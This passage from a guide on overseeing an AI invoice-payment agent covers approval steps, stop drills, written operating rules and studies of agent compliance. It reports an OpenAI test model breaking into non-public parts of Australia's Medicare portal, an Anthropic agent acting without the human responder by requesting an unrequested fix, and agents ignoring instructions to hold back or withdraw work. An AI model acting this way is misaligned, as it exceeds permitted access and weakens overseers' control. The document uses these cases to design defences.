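| Accountable owner | Answers for what the agent does | Finance manager | Known faults stay unfixed because everyone thinks they belong to someone else |
| Approver | Says yes or no to one action | Duty clerk | The request waits, or the agent carries on without an answer |
| Stopper | Switches the agent off | Administrator by day, warehouse shift supervisor at other times | The agent keeps paying until Monday |
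| Risk accepter | Agrees in writing to the harm that the controls leave possible | Finance director | The company runs a risk that nobody chose |
| Informer | Tells suppliers, staff, the bank and the authorities | Head of purchasing | People who could protect themselves don't know they need to |

The owner and the risk accepter should be different people where possible. The finance manager wants the agent to save her clerks' time, so she isn't the best judge of whether payments below £25,000 can go out unreviewed. Clinton says that only people with the authority to accept a risk should do so, and here that means the director.

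Stopping the agent requires much less seniority. A mistaken stop delays some payments by a day, so the shift supervisor can be allowed to stop the agent without understanding how it works. Only the owner should restart it.

The person responsible for telling others about an incident also needs a phone number that suppliers can call. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

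### Eighty-four days to an inbox

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and searched the files there. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

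Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address meant for tip-offs from the public |
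| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline after confirming the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute are told |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also dates the breach to 18 June, its discovery to August and OpenAI's email to the government to 10 September. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those 84 days without telling the government, and nobody had noticed it for most of the rest. OpenAI found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of earlier runs.

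The email then waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a security centre staffed around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that was prone to hoaxes, as the minister Katy Gallagher conceded in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency also did not seem to have a full list of people to tell. On day nine, someone in Gallagher's office texted to ask whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

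The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Early notices often contain mistakes, so they should mark what is still unconfirmed and give a time for the next update.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went further at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying that the response "was not good enough" and that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic had no breach to report, which made it easier for its head of safeguards to tell the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days.

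The wholesaler's informer could make it a rule to phone a named person at any supplier whose money or data may be affected. She would call the same day, even if she had already sent an email, and keep trying until someone there confirmed that they had understood.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant duties apply to a narrower group than the wholesaler might expect. The EU AI Act places them on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and paying invoices isn't on its list. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must:

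- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell the system's provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

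The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it leaves out near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 allows two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The provider must meet these deadlines, but if a company using the system can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the company. That is a good reason for the company to keep the provider's emergency number on file.

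California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, but not their customers, to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Australia, the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, officials would consider deadlines for reporting incidents involving agents, but there is no duty to report or start date yet. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). NIST's October tenets on agent identity, described earlier, are non-binding guidance.

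UK data protection law, which is older, is more likely to affect the wholesaler. If the agent leaked the payroll files, the company would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator.

### A request on Friday night

At 9.10pm on a Friday, the invoice agent receives a £14,000 invoice from a haulage firm. The invoice matches an order, but the bank account is new, and the covering email says deliveries will stop on Monday unless the wholesaler pays. Everyone in finance has gone home. The next batch of payments goes out at 6pm on Saturday.

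1. **Trigger.** The accounting system finds that the account isn't on the clerks' approved list and holds the payment. It would do this even if the agent saw nothing odd.
2. **Message.** The harness sends a request with its own reference number, asking for a decision on this payment only.
3. **Recipient.** It goes to the duty clerk's phone. The rota gives her name and her deputy's.
4. **Evidence.** She sees the amount, the old and new account numbers, the order, and the email that announced the change. The request also shows the firm's phone number from the company's records and explains what each answer will do. OpenAI similarly recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service.
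5. **Deadline.** She has until noon on Saturday, because a request at night shouldn't oblige her to decide at night.
6. **No answer.** At noon the request passes to her deputy. If he hasn't answered by 5.30pm, the payment stays on hold until Monday and the owner gets a note that the request expired.
7. **Decision.** The clerk signs in to the accounting system as herself and records her answer there. A reply sent to the agent wouldn't count, since the agent could misread it. Her approval covers this amount and this account number, and lapses if either changes.

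She rings the haulage firm on Saturday morning and gets a recorded message. She can't confirm the account, so she leaves the payment on hold. The delay might annoy the firm, and the wholesaler might miss a delivery, but it can still pay on Monday. If the email was false, paying on Saturday would probably have lost the £14,000.

Step 6 matters because an agent that gets no answer may decide for itself. By Clinton's paraphrase of its reasoning, Anthropic's incident-response agent noted that the human wasn't there and asked what would happen if it fixed the problem itself. It then requested a fix that nobody had asked for. Without the required code review, it could have treated the lack of an answer as permission.

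When nobody replies to an agent's request, however, the system shouldn't always leave things as they are. Suppose the agent notices at 5.15pm that a queued payment looks like a duplicate, and asks whether to hold it. The payment will go out at six unless it is stopped, so the system should hold it if nobody replies. For each kind of request, the team chooses the default that is easier to reverse on Monday.

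### Whether a "no" stops anything

The clerk's rejection is useful only if the payment then stays unsent. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents and the software around them obey such decisions. They separate two obligations. Refusal safety means that nothing a person has rejected happens afterwards, even briefly. Bounded authorization completeness means that everything a person has approved gets done within a set number of steps, as long as it is still possible and the conditions of the approval still hold. At any moment,

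outstanding work = actions approved in the latest decision − actions already completed

The researchers checked the results in the affected systems and ignored the agent's own report of what it had done.

| Layer | Test | Approved but not done | Rejected but done anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 retail cases on each of three models, with one approval and one rejection per case | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
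| Harness (CrewAI) | Resuming after a pause for approval | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Harness (Google ADK) | Two approvals sent together, in three tasks per model | One of the two, every time | None reported |
| Workflow (n8n) | 59 public workflows | Not measured | 4 of 59 |

The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. They failed mostly by asking again for permission or losing track. GPT-6.1-Sol once cancelled one order and then asked for permission to cancel a second, which the person had already approved. In 3,300 further runs with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished. None carried out a rejected action, but each model was tested on only 100 rejections, so a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent can't be ruled out.

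CrewAI's failures came from a scheduling fault, not from the model's judgement. In certain branching tasks, the software saved the approval but never put the approved step back in its schedule. When Deng's team fixed this, all 672 approved actions went through. With Google's ADK, sending the two approvals separately avoided the loss.

A third harness, Agno, acted on outdated approvals. In one banking test, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then broke that condition, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases with each model. In another test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, but the withdrawn transfer ran before the agent had processed the message. The wholesaler could have the same problem if a clerk approves a payment at noon and learns at two that the account is false.

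The four n8n failures are the most worrying for a company whose documented process includes an approval step. (n8n is a program for linking applications into automated workflows.) Three of the workflows waited for a decision but didn't check what it was, so they still sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post even after a rejection. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the record. A reviewer who checked only that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four.

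These results don't measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults and repeated many of them. CrewAI's 50 per cent comes from 42 original proposals run under different conditions. The tests also covered only particular versions of each product, and vendors may since have fixed any of these faults.

The wholesaler can run the same kind of test in an hour on its test system. A clerk approves one payment and rejects another, approves two at once, approves one just before someone restarts the harness, and withdraws an approval before six o'clock. Each time, someone checks the payment queue. Testing approvals matters as much as testing rejections, because losing an approval to cancel a payment can cost money.

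### How many requests a person can read

A working approval step still depends on somebody reading the requests. The team can estimate the load from

review time per day = requests per day × minutes needed for a real review

Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to compare an invoice with its order and check the supplier's history. Reviewing the day's 30 payments would take three hours. If she has only 45 minutes, she can spend 90 seconds on each payment or review seven or eight properly. A manager who asks her to approve all 30 in that time has in effect decided that she won't read them carefully.

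If she approves 98 per cent of requests, the agent may be very accurate or she may be approving them without checking, and the approval rate alone won't show which. The team can look at how long she takes, since she can't have done a six-minute check if she approves after four seconds. It can also add an occasional false request that the accounting system is set to refuse, and see whether she catches it. She should know that the team does this, but not when. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated monitors, whose alerts people have to sort and verify, so more sensitive monitors also create more work.

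Automatic limits can take over most of the checking. The accounting system will apply the same rules on orders, daily totals and approved accounts to every invoice. The clerk can then handle the cases that need information from outside the system, such as whether a supplier really has changed banks. In a month with ten payments above £25,000 and three changed accounts to confirm by phone, at six minutes for each payment and 15 for each call, she would spend an hour and three-quarters on approvals and have time to do them properly.

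The limits block unusual but genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones, and if this happens every week, people will look for a way round them. OpenAI advises telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. These exceptions add to the clerk's load, so the team should repeat the calculation after the first month.

### Blame without control

A serious objection to putting a person's name on every approval is that the person can take the blame for a system other people designed. A clerk approving an agent's payments didn't choose the agent, can't see how it reached its proposal, and may have 90 seconds to decide. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company can point to her name and a timestamp in the log and say that a human was in control. She might be safer with no approval step.

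The objection is right about many approval steps, including any in which the clerk's "no" has no effect. But removing her name wouldn't give anyone else control over the payment. It would make more sense to hold her responsible only for what she could decide. To decide, she needs the evidence to judge the request, enough time to read it, freedom to refuse without being punished for the delay, and a system that blocks the payment when she refuses. If any of these is missing, the result is the responsibility of the finance manager, who is in charge of how the approval step works.

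Under this arrangement, the clerk would still answer for approving a changed account without making the phone call, if she had time to make it, but not for a false account number that didn't appear in the request. The director would answer for accepting that nobody reviews payments below £25,000. OpenAI similarly says whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, although it sells agents and benefits from that division of responsibility.

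Writing this down beforehand gives the clerk some protection, but a company looking for someone to blame can ignore its own document. She would be better protected if she had the right to return a request unanswered when the evidence is inadequate, while the payment stays on hold. The owner could also use the number of requests she returns to judge whether the approval step is working.

### Practising the stop

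OpenAI recommends that every agent in production have a document setting out who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also recommends drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data.

A drill should test people as well as switches, so the wholesaler holds one on a Saturday, using the test system, with the administrator deliberately unreachable. It might go like this:

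| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.00pm | A colleague playing a supplier rings to say that a payment went to the wrong account |
| 4.12pm | The head of purchasing calls the administrator and gets no answer |
| 4.25pm | She reaches the shift supervisor, who switches the agent off |
| 4.40pm | Someone remembers that payments are still in the six o'clock queue |
| 5.10pm | The finance manager answers her phone and cancels them |

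In the drill, the agent stopped after 25 minutes, but the payments took 70 minutes to stop. The team should use the longer figure when it estimates its exposure. The supervisor could stop the agent but not the payments. He needs a second switch that holds the whole batch, which would have ended the drill at 4.25.

The team should also stop the live agent once, on a quiet morning, because the production system may not behave like the test copy. Before the agent restarts, the finance manager checks what it left half done, because an invoice whose payment request went out just before the stop could otherwise be paid twice.

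## Turning unwritten decisions into written rules

The clerk who used to pay the wholesaler's invoices phoned some suppliers before paying them. She called the haulage firm whenever its invoice came from an unfamiliar email address, and she called a small printing company every time because criminals had once taken over its mailbox. Each check was an implicit operating decision, a choice that staff make by habit and nobody has recorded. The agent took over her work without these checks, so it could pay the printer without calling and still stay within its permissions.

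*Premortem: Your 2028 agentic AI pilot program failed* (Engelland, 2026), published by the Thomson Reuters Institute, illustrates the problem with a fictional law firm. The firm gives an agent its conflicts check, which looks for clashes between a new client and existing ones. The documented check has four steps. In practice it takes seven, plus a phone call to Linda in accounting, who has worked there for 19 years and remembers exceptions that nobody wrote down. The call isn't documented, so the agent doesn't make it. It finds no recorded conflict and sends a new client to the one practice group the partners had privately agreed would never serve it. An associate bills six hours before anyone notices.

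Engelland made up the firm, so the story isn't evidence of how often this happens. But it shows why a reviewer who reads only the official procedure could approve an agent that will fail during routine work.

### Finding the decisions

People asked to list their habits tend to leave out the oldest ones, which no longer feel like decisions, so records of unusual cases are a better place to start. The wholesaler's administrator can export a year of payments that somebody held, edited, paid early or sent outside the six o'clock batch, along with every agent proposal that a clerk changed or rejected.

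Suppose the export contains 140 payments, and 80 have a written explanation, such as a price dispute. The team sorts the other 60 by supplier and finds that 22 went to the same three companies after a short delay. Somebody was treating those companies differently, and the reason isn't in the records.

The interviews can then begin with actual cases. "Why did you hold this payment on 3 March?" is easier to answer than "What is your process?" The interviewer can also ask what the clerk would tell a temporary replacement, and whom she calls when she is stuck. The team can give two clerks the same ten awkward invoices to work through separately. If they would handle an invoice differently, the company hasn't yet decided how to treat it, and someone has to decide before the agent handles one like it.

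Some habits shouldn't become rules. If the printer secured its mailbox years ago, a written rule would preserve a precaution that no longer has a purpose. The finance manager should choose which habits to keep, because the clerk may not know whether the original reason still holds. A company may also want to keep a reason private. Engelland's law firm could have recorded that two clients must not share a practice group and left out the quarrel behind it.

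### The form of a usable rule

An operating rule states what the agent may do, when it must stop and who decides. Many instructions that companies give to agents are vaguer. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of the instruction files that coding agents load when they start work, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and classed only 58.6 per cent as both explicit and specific enough to act on. They advise writing each rule as a command that covers one concrete behaviour, without qualifiers such as "when appropriate".

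The invoice agent's "query anything odd" is phrased as a command, but it leaves the agent to decide what counts as odd. These rules replace parts of it, using three of the review's findings:

| | Changed bank account | Repeated invoice | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | The account isn't on the clerks' approved list | The order is already paid in full, or an established supplier's payment history is empty | No approved order covers the charge |
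| **Permitted** | Prepare the payment and ask the duty clerk to confirm the account | Hold the invoice and send the clerk both documents | Report the charge and its due date |
| **Forbidden** | Release the payment or edit the approved list | Schedule a payment or create a new order | Pay, renew, or create or approve an order |
| **Who decides exceptions** | Nobody; the payment waits until a clerk reaches the supplier | Duty clerk | Head of purchasing |
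| **Reason** | Anyone can email a false account number | Suppliers resend unpaid invoices, sometimes under new numbers | A small payment can commit the company to a long contract |
| **Owner** | Finance manager | Finance manager | Head of purchasing |
| **Review date** | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| **Test** | Email a new account number, then an invoice; no money leaves | Resend a paid invoice under a new number; no money leaves | Send a renewal notice with no order; the agent reports it and does nothing else |

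Writing down the reason for a rule lets someone who joins later judge whether the rule still applies. Without the reason, people tend either to delete a rule that looks pointless or to keep it forever because they are afraid to remove it. As in the earlier tests, the team should test the rule with an ordinary invoice that ought to go through.

### Instruction, check and enforced limit

The same rule can have three strengths. An instruction is text that the model reads and is supposed to follow. A check detects a possible breach and warns someone, but lets the action continue. An enforced limit blocks the action whatever the model decides. The rule on changed bank accounts could take any of these forms:

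| Strength | At the wholesaler | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | The prompt tells the agent not to pay a changed account until a clerk confirms it | The model overlooks the instruction or reasons its way around it, a summary omits it, or an email falsely claims that a clerk has confirmed |
| **Check** | The harness compares the account with the last one used and texts the duty clerk if they differ | She is asleep at six o'clock, or has had so many false alarms that she ignores this one |
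| **Enforced limit** | The accounting system won't release the money until a clerk adds the account to the approved list | The agent finds a login that can edit the list, someone pays through the bank's website instead, or the clerk phones the number in the false email |

A check only warns, so it suits mistakes that someone can correct afterwards. In another use, from OpenAI, a model flags ambiguous cases and recommends that a person look at them. The wholesaler needs the enforced limit for changed accounts, but it may also keep the other two. The instruction keeps the agent from preparing payments that the system will refuse, and the text message gives the clerk more time to make her call.

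A team can't tell a rule's strength from its wording alone. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) looked at security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code, the coding agent that reads them, had a built-in control for each. Only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. Rules containing "never" or "must" were not reliably more likely to have one than rules with milder wording. A developer who writes "never commit secrets" gets no warning if nothing enforces it. The unmatched rules may still have had some protection, because Yan didn't count extra checks that developers had built themselves. The wholesaler can make the difference clear by recording each rule's strength next to its text.

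### Rules that no system can enforce

A company can enforce more rules if it is willing to write code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) estimates that fixed checks could enforce 74 per cent of the security and safety requirements in three sets of agent tests, often by validating a request before it goes through. That is far above Yan's figure, partly because Yan counted only controls that need no new code and partly because the two studies started from different rules.

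The remaining rules are hard to enforce, sometimes because they depend on what a text means. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) contrasts a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, which a program can enforce by adding up the transfers, with a ban on emailing personal information to people outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient, but whoever or whatever judges whether the email contains personal information can make mistakes.

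A rule can also depend on facts that aren't available to the system. One of Yan's examples allows an agent to delete a team of other agents only after every member has shut down, but the permission system has no information about whether they have. At the wholesaler, the accounting system can require a clerk to tick a box saying she phoned the supplier, but it can't verify that she did. Other rules concern the order of events or the movement of data between steps. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that checks on single tool calls can't detect either, and proposes enforcing these rules in the operating system, where more of the agent's activity is visible.

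When a company can't mechanically enforce the rule it wants, it can often enforce a stricter one. The wholesaler can't stop the agent from revealing one supplier's prices to another, but it can stop the agent from sending any email and have clerks send its drafts. Yan doesn't count a control as a match if it also blocks many safe actions. That is sensible for measuring coverage, but a finance department might still accept the extra work.

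Where blocking everything would be impractical, the team can split the rule. For "Query anything odd", software can check a few measurable conditions, such as a price more than 3 per cent above the order, while a clerk reads a sample of the remaining invoices for oddities nobody listed. The team should record that the second part depends on the clerk's judgement, so that nobody later mistakes it for an enforced limit.

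### How rules could help the next deployment

Suppose the wholesaler next wants an agent to pay employees' expense claims. If the rules are written down, the new team can reuse the boundaries, tests and recorded exceptions. The accounting system's hold on unapproved accounts already covers any program that pays through it. The team can adapt the old tests, for example by submitting the same train ticket twice. It can also check the recorded exceptions for awkward cases the company has already settled, so it doesn't have to find Linda again.

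Turning unwritten decisions into written rules may help, but that depends on whether agents follow the rules, whether following them improves the results, and whether a rule from one deployment suits another. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose work leaves files that researchers can inspect.

### Whether agents follow written rules

Voria and colleagues compared the instructions given to agents in real projects with the code the agents then produced. They were able to write programs that tested compliance with 2,053 instructions. The agents always followed 54.4 per cent of these, never followed 37.3 per cent, and sometimes followed the other 8.3 per cent. So a team that checks a few rules and finds them all obeyed has learned little about the rest.

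The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant code changes to check, and only 71.3 per cent of a sample of the testing programs measured what they were supposed to. When Voria's team kept only instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86.2 per cent were still at one extreme or the other.

Agents seem much more likely to follow rules that add a step than rules that demand restraint. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on 106 tasks from open-source projects that have rules about AI-written code. For rules that add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code or verifying that it works, putting the rule in a file the agent reads, adding a one-sentence reminder or giving one round of feedback raised compliance to between 77 and 100 per cent. Rules that demanded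 restraint failed with every agent. None refused on its own to do work that a project had banned, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where it was explicitly told to withdraw it.

This is bad news for the wholesaler, because all three of its rules require the agent to hold back from acting. The agent might attach the order number to every payment and still pay an invoice it should have held. The models that Deng and colleagues tested did obey when a person rejected a particular action, so agents may find a standing ban harder to follow than a rejection given at the time. Either way, the rules that would prevent the worst losses most need enforcement.

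Giving agents the rules before they start work helps somewhat. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) gave agents each project's policies in advance on 500 coding tasks and reports an average compliance gain of 8.75 per cent. *SOP-Bench* (2025) tests 11 models on industrial operating procedures that people wrote and a model then revised for consistency and completeness. It is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can follow a complete procedure, but not of how it handles one with missing steps.

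### Whether following them improves the results

An agent can follow written instructions without doing better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks, with and without the instruction files that the projects' developers had written. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they did more testing and exploring, and they cost over 20 per cent more to run on average.

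Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with two agents. When he examined the near misses, he found that the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. One agent had built an entire requested feature but introduced a bug that no written rule would have prevented. His study covered only 17 tasks, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

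Khatri found one case where a written warning seemed to save time. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes to run. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt, compared with 3.67 without it, and average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The result comes from an unplanned comparison on five tasks, and the other agent showed no such saving. Still, the warning resembles what an incident review produces, because it records a specific problem in the project that the agent couldn't have guessed.

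*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the clearest positive result, which is also about speed. Agents with an instruction file finished in a median of 70 seconds, compared with 99 seconds without one, and produced about 20 per cent less output text. This conflicts with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, possibly because the studies used different files, agents and tasks.

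These studies measure whether one agent complied, finished its task or worked faster. None of them counts incidents across successive deployments under the same rules. The claim that written rules make the next deployment safer is therefore an inference from how such rules work, and from the fact that a limit enforced in a shared system still applies when a new agent is added.

### What checklists in surgery suggest

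Supporters of written procedures often cite surgery, where researchers have measured harm directly. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Other improvements over the same period may have contributed, but a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals by Haugen and colleagues (2015) also found a large drop in complications.

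But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths or complications after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted checklists. One common explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks, though the study couldn't confirm this.

These results suggest that a short written list can reduce harm when a team stops and uses it, but that issuing one doesn't guarantee less harm. They apply best to people, such as the team running the pre-mortem or the clerk confirming a bank account, and provide little evidence about an agent reading a prompt. A surgical checklist works partly by making colleagues speak to each other before the first incision, which a paragraph in the invoice agent's instructions does not do.

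### What written rules cost

Reasonable rules can conflict. For example, "pay hauliers within two days" conflicts with "hold any payment to a changed account" when a haulage firm changes banks. The team should decide in advance which rule takes priority and test that case, because otherwise the agent will decide.

Every rule in the prompt also adds text that the company pays for the model to read on each task. It is less clear that a longer prompt makes an agent disobey. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to add a short comment to every function it wrote, across 1,650 sessions. Lengthening the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to compliance, and neither did a contradictory instruction in another file. But the rule was trivial, and length or contradictions might matter more for a rule that needs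 judgement. Compliance did tend to fall as a session went on, with the odds of compliance dropping by about 5.6 per cent for each further function, although the decline was uneven and McMillan hadn't planned to look for it. The wholesaler could easily guard against this by starting a fresh session for each invoice.

Once the accounting system enforces a rule, the team can shorten the instruction to one line or remove it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining the remaining instructions like configuration. For the wholesaler, that would mean recording each change and who approved it.

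Rules that nobody maintains go out of date. They may name an approver who has left or set a limit that made sense before prices rose. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on agents' stored memories in which, once the facts had reversed, agents that kept every old entry did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. An agent that reads two different limits for the same payment faces a similar problem, although the experiment tested memories rather than operating rules.

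Copying a rule into a new setting can also do harm. Suppose the team gives the changed-account rule to an agent that pays wages. Employees change banks often, and the rule has no exceptions, so an employee who can't answer the phone on payday goes unpaid over the weekend. The reason for the rule still applies, because anyone can email a false account number, but wages need a different remedy, perhaps a deadline for changes a week before payday. Whoever copies a rule should rewrite its condition and exceptions and run its test again. Voria and colleagues add that a team can't assume a new agent will follow the rules its predecessor followed.

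### When a review expires

Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how a careful review can become outdated even when nobody has changed the agent's permissions. Clinton describes an agent with three tools, which let it read production logs that contained no personal information, use Slack to open an incident channel and run the response, and draft a document for the postmortem.

His team put its four questions to the agent before approving it:

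- **Untrusted content:** none, because everything it read was internal and an attacker would need an insider or a stolen account.
- **Actions:** it could read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It couldn't edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside services.
- **Blast radius:** at worst, it might post some mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that few people could see.
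- **Observability:** every action went to the company's security monitoring system, where anything unexpected should surface within minutes.

In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, leaving its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent noticed that it had already found the cause in an error report. Before a human responder arrived, it asked a coding agent over Slack for a fix (the request described earlier), which it had never done before. The coding agent submitted its fix for review, and a person checked it before it reached production.

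The list of permitted actions was still accurate, since the agent had only sent a Slack message. But that message could now lead to a code change because of who was reading it. Clinton says the new worst case is an uploaded code change that contains a line from the production logs. A reviewer could have spotted this risk earlier by asking what each recipient of the agent's messages could do. The human review still applied because it was attached to the code rather than the agent's instructions, so it didn't depend on anyone predicting what the new model would try.

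This account of one agent comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Clinton says his team reconstructed the agent's reasoning from the logs afterwards, but he doesn't say whether the monitoring system flagged the request within minutes, as the review had predicted. He presents the episode as a success for the controls, and Anthropic now routinely uses such requests between agents. If the recipient had been able to change production without review, the upgrade could have caused an outage.

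Clinton also argues that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't keep up with systems that change faster than that. A review date is still useful as a backstop, but the wholesaler should reopen its review whenever:

- the vendor changes the model, including an automatic update to a newer version;
- someone changes the instructions, the harness or how the agent stores memories;
- a tool, credential or data source is added or gains new powers;
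- outsiders become able to write to something the agent reads;
- another agent starts sending it work or acting on its messages;
- someone removes an approval step or raises a limit;
- the agent moves to a different machine or cloud service;
- the owner, an approver or the employee whose habit became a rule leaves;
- the business changes, for example by paying suppliers in a new country;
- an incident or near miss occurs, or staff start requesting exceptions every week.

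Most of these don't require repeating the whole review. After a model update, the team can rerun the rules' tests and the awkward invoices in an afternoon, then check the first week's logs for actions the agent has never taken before. A new way of sending money would require a new effect inventory and another meeting.

The wholesaler may not hear about a model update, because its vendor chooses the model. The wholesaler can ask for notice in the contract, or for the right to stay on a fixed version until it finishes testing. If the harness records the model version with each task, the administrator can also set an alert for the first invoice that a new version handles.
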